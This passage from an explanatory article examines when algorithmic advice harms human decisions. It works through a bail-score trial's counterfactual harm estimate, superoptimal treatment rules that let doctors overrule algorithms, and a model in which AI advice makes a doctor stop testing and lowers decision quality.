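The trial compares average error rates, so it tests for expected-utility harm with the unaided judge as the reference. It does not estimate how often the score led the judge to make a mistake she would have avoided alone, though the published counts allow a rough estimate.

| | Cases | Judge's decision matched the recommendation | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
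| Judge alone | 943 | 69.9% | 25.2% |
| Judge with the score | 948 | 75.5% | 25.6% |

The judge set cash bail almost equally often with and without the recommendation, but seeing it raised her rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The recommendation must therefore have changed her decision in at least 5.6% of cases. Only one of the two options is correct in each case, so every changed decision either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the total number of mistakes stayed the same, half of the changes corrected mistakes and half created them, so the recommendation did counterfactual harm in at least 2.8% of cases.

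This figure is uncertain because the 5.6 points have a standard error of 2 and the true change in mistakes may not be exactly zero. But the definition of harm still matters, because a court that cared only about average accuracy could regard the score as harmless and useless, while a harm-averse court would have a reason to stop using it.

"Harm" here also covers losses to different people. Unnecessary bail hurts the arrested person, while release followed by a crime mainly hurts somebody else. If the user is the arrested person and only his liberty counts, any cash bail is a loss to him, whether or not he would have committed a crime.

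Ben-Michael and colleagues also note that whether a decision is correct may depend on what would happen under bail as well as after release. Their measure counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime after release, even if he would also commit one with bail set. If the score led the judge to set bail for more people who would offend either way, and for fewer whom bail would have deterred, crime would rise while her measured accuracy stayed the same. The measure also leaves out people whom bail would cause to commit a crime, a group that made up 12% of defendants in the bail example from *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Counting these groups separately could change the study's conclusion but would require stronger assumptions.

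### When a person should overrule the algorithm

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule for when the judge should follow the score. Under their rule, she follows it only if doing so would reduce mistakes even in the worst case compatible with the data. This means she relies on her own judgement unless the score flags a risk of violence and rates the other two risks as fairly high. The estimated gain is only 0.4 percentage points.

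In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) instead treat the decision a person would make alone as additional information for the algorithm. Like the men's own preferences in Mueller and Pearl's example, a doctor's intended treatment can reflect something missing from the records, such as how frail a patient looks.

The following invented example has four groups of equal size.

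| Patient | Doctor alone would | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | treat | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Younger | not treat | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Older | treat | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Older | not treat | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An algorithm that knows only a patient's age recommends treatment for everyone, because average survival is 0.65 with treatment in both age groups and lower without it. When the doctor decides alone, survival is 0.8 for younger patients and 0.55 for older ones, or 0.675 overall. The best rule is to let her overrule the algorithm for younger patients and to treat all older patients, which gives a survival rate of 0.725.

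Stensrud and colleagues call such rules superoptimal and prove that they do at least as well as the usual optimal rules, which ignore the person's intention. In the example, "always follow the algorithm" and "always follow the doctor" are both among the rules that use age and intention, so the best of these rules cannot do worse than either. If the records already contain every factor that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome, the intention adds nothing and the superoptimal rule is the same as the usual optimal one.

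The guarantee concerns expected utility. In the last row of the table, the rule treats patients whom the doctor would have left untreated, and survival rises from 0.5 to 0.7. But up to 30% of this group could be people who die with treatment but would have lived without it. A sufficiently harm-averse hospital might therefore let the doctor overrule the algorithm for these patients too, although more of them would die.

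The method also depends on doctors stating what they would have done. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that this is difficult once an algorithm makes the decisions, because a doctor who cannot act on her preference has little reason to state it or even think about it. The paper proposes sequential decision rules called initiation regimes, which avoid this problem and are still guaranteed to outperform the human decision-maker.

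### Advice that replaces the doctor's own tests

A doctor may also think less about a case even when she makes the decision herself. *Does AI Help or Harm?* uses an economic model to show how this can happen when she has to pay for any tests she runs after seeing the advice. In the model, she maximises net utility, which is gross utility (the quality of the final decision) minus the cost of the tests.

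In the paper's main example, a patient has one of three conditions.

| Condition | Probability | Payoff from treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | 1 | 44.5% | 0% |
| Treatment is unsafe | 0.6 | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 | 85.6% | 100% |

Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. Treating everyone would average 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2, so without further information the doctor would treat nobody. She can also run tests, which reduce her utility in proportion to how much uncertainty they remove. She runs enough to reach the treatment rates in the fourth column. Her gross utility is then 0.3 × 0.445 − 0.6 × 3 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.856, or about 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves a net utility of 0.120, which is better than the 0 she would get by treating nobody.

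Now an AI tells her, without error, whether the patient's condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient without testing. If it isn't, the chance that treatment is unsafe is two in three, and the possible gain from finding a low-risk patient no longer justifies the cost of testing, so she leaves all these patients untreated. Gross utility is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and net utility is the same because she runs no tests. The AI has raised net utility by 0.180 but lowered gross utility by 0.064, or 17.6%.

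For every 1,000 patients, about 14 more people with the severe condition get treatment, and about 9 avoid unsafe treatment, but about 133 low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. Expected benefit is 0.069 and expected counterfactual harm is 0.133. The difference between them is the fall of 0.064. The joint distribution is fully determined here because, with the AI, every patient with a given condition gets the same decision. Using the AI therefore harms patients under both definitions.

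Changing whose utility counts reverses the conclusion about harm. The doctor is better off with the AI because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the loss in decision quality. If the burden of testing in the model fell on patients instead, as pain or expense, they would be better off too. The paper uses gross utility because hospitals often judge decisions separately from the effort behind them. This measure suits a patient who bears none of that effort, but a health service that pays for the tests would have to include their cost.

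Such a loss cannot happen with only two possible conditions. Suppose a patient is either ill or healthy, and the doctor tests until she is 90% sure which. If the advice leaves her 70% sure, she keeps testing until she reaches 90%. If it makes her 95% sure, she stops testing, but she is surer than the tests would have made her. Advice therefore stops the testing only when it makes her at least as sure as the tests would have.

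To generalise this, the proof plots the expected quality of the final decision against the doctor's initial belief that the patient is ill. Without tests, the graph is made of straight lines and bends only upwards, because the doctor can switch to a better action as her belief changes. Where testing is worthwhile, she tests until her belief reaches one of two stopping points, so a straight line between those points replaces that part of the graph, which still bends only upwards. Advice can raise or lower her belief, but the average of her possible new beliefs equals her original one. On a graph of this shape, the expected quality averaged over those new beliefs is therefore never lower than it was at the original belief.

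When there are three possible conditions, advice that settles one question can remove the reason to investigate another. In the example, testing was worthwhile because a patient might have a severe condition, and the tests also identified some low-risk patients. Once the AI had ruled out the severe condition, the doctor stopped testing while still quite unsure whether treatment was safe.

More informative advice can make decisions worse. The paper proves that whenever some advice lowers decision quality, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower quality, because the doctor relies on it sooner.

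These results assume a perfectly rational doctor, and the paper does not test them on real doctors. It recommends that hospitals record follow-up tests as well as final decisions. In the example, hospitals could also require doctors to keep testing patients whom the AI classes as not severe. If doctors treated these patients at the same rates as without the AI, gross utility would be about 0.407, higher than with either the AI or the doctor's tests alone. The doctor would not choose to do the extra tests on her own, because for her their burden outweighs the improvement.
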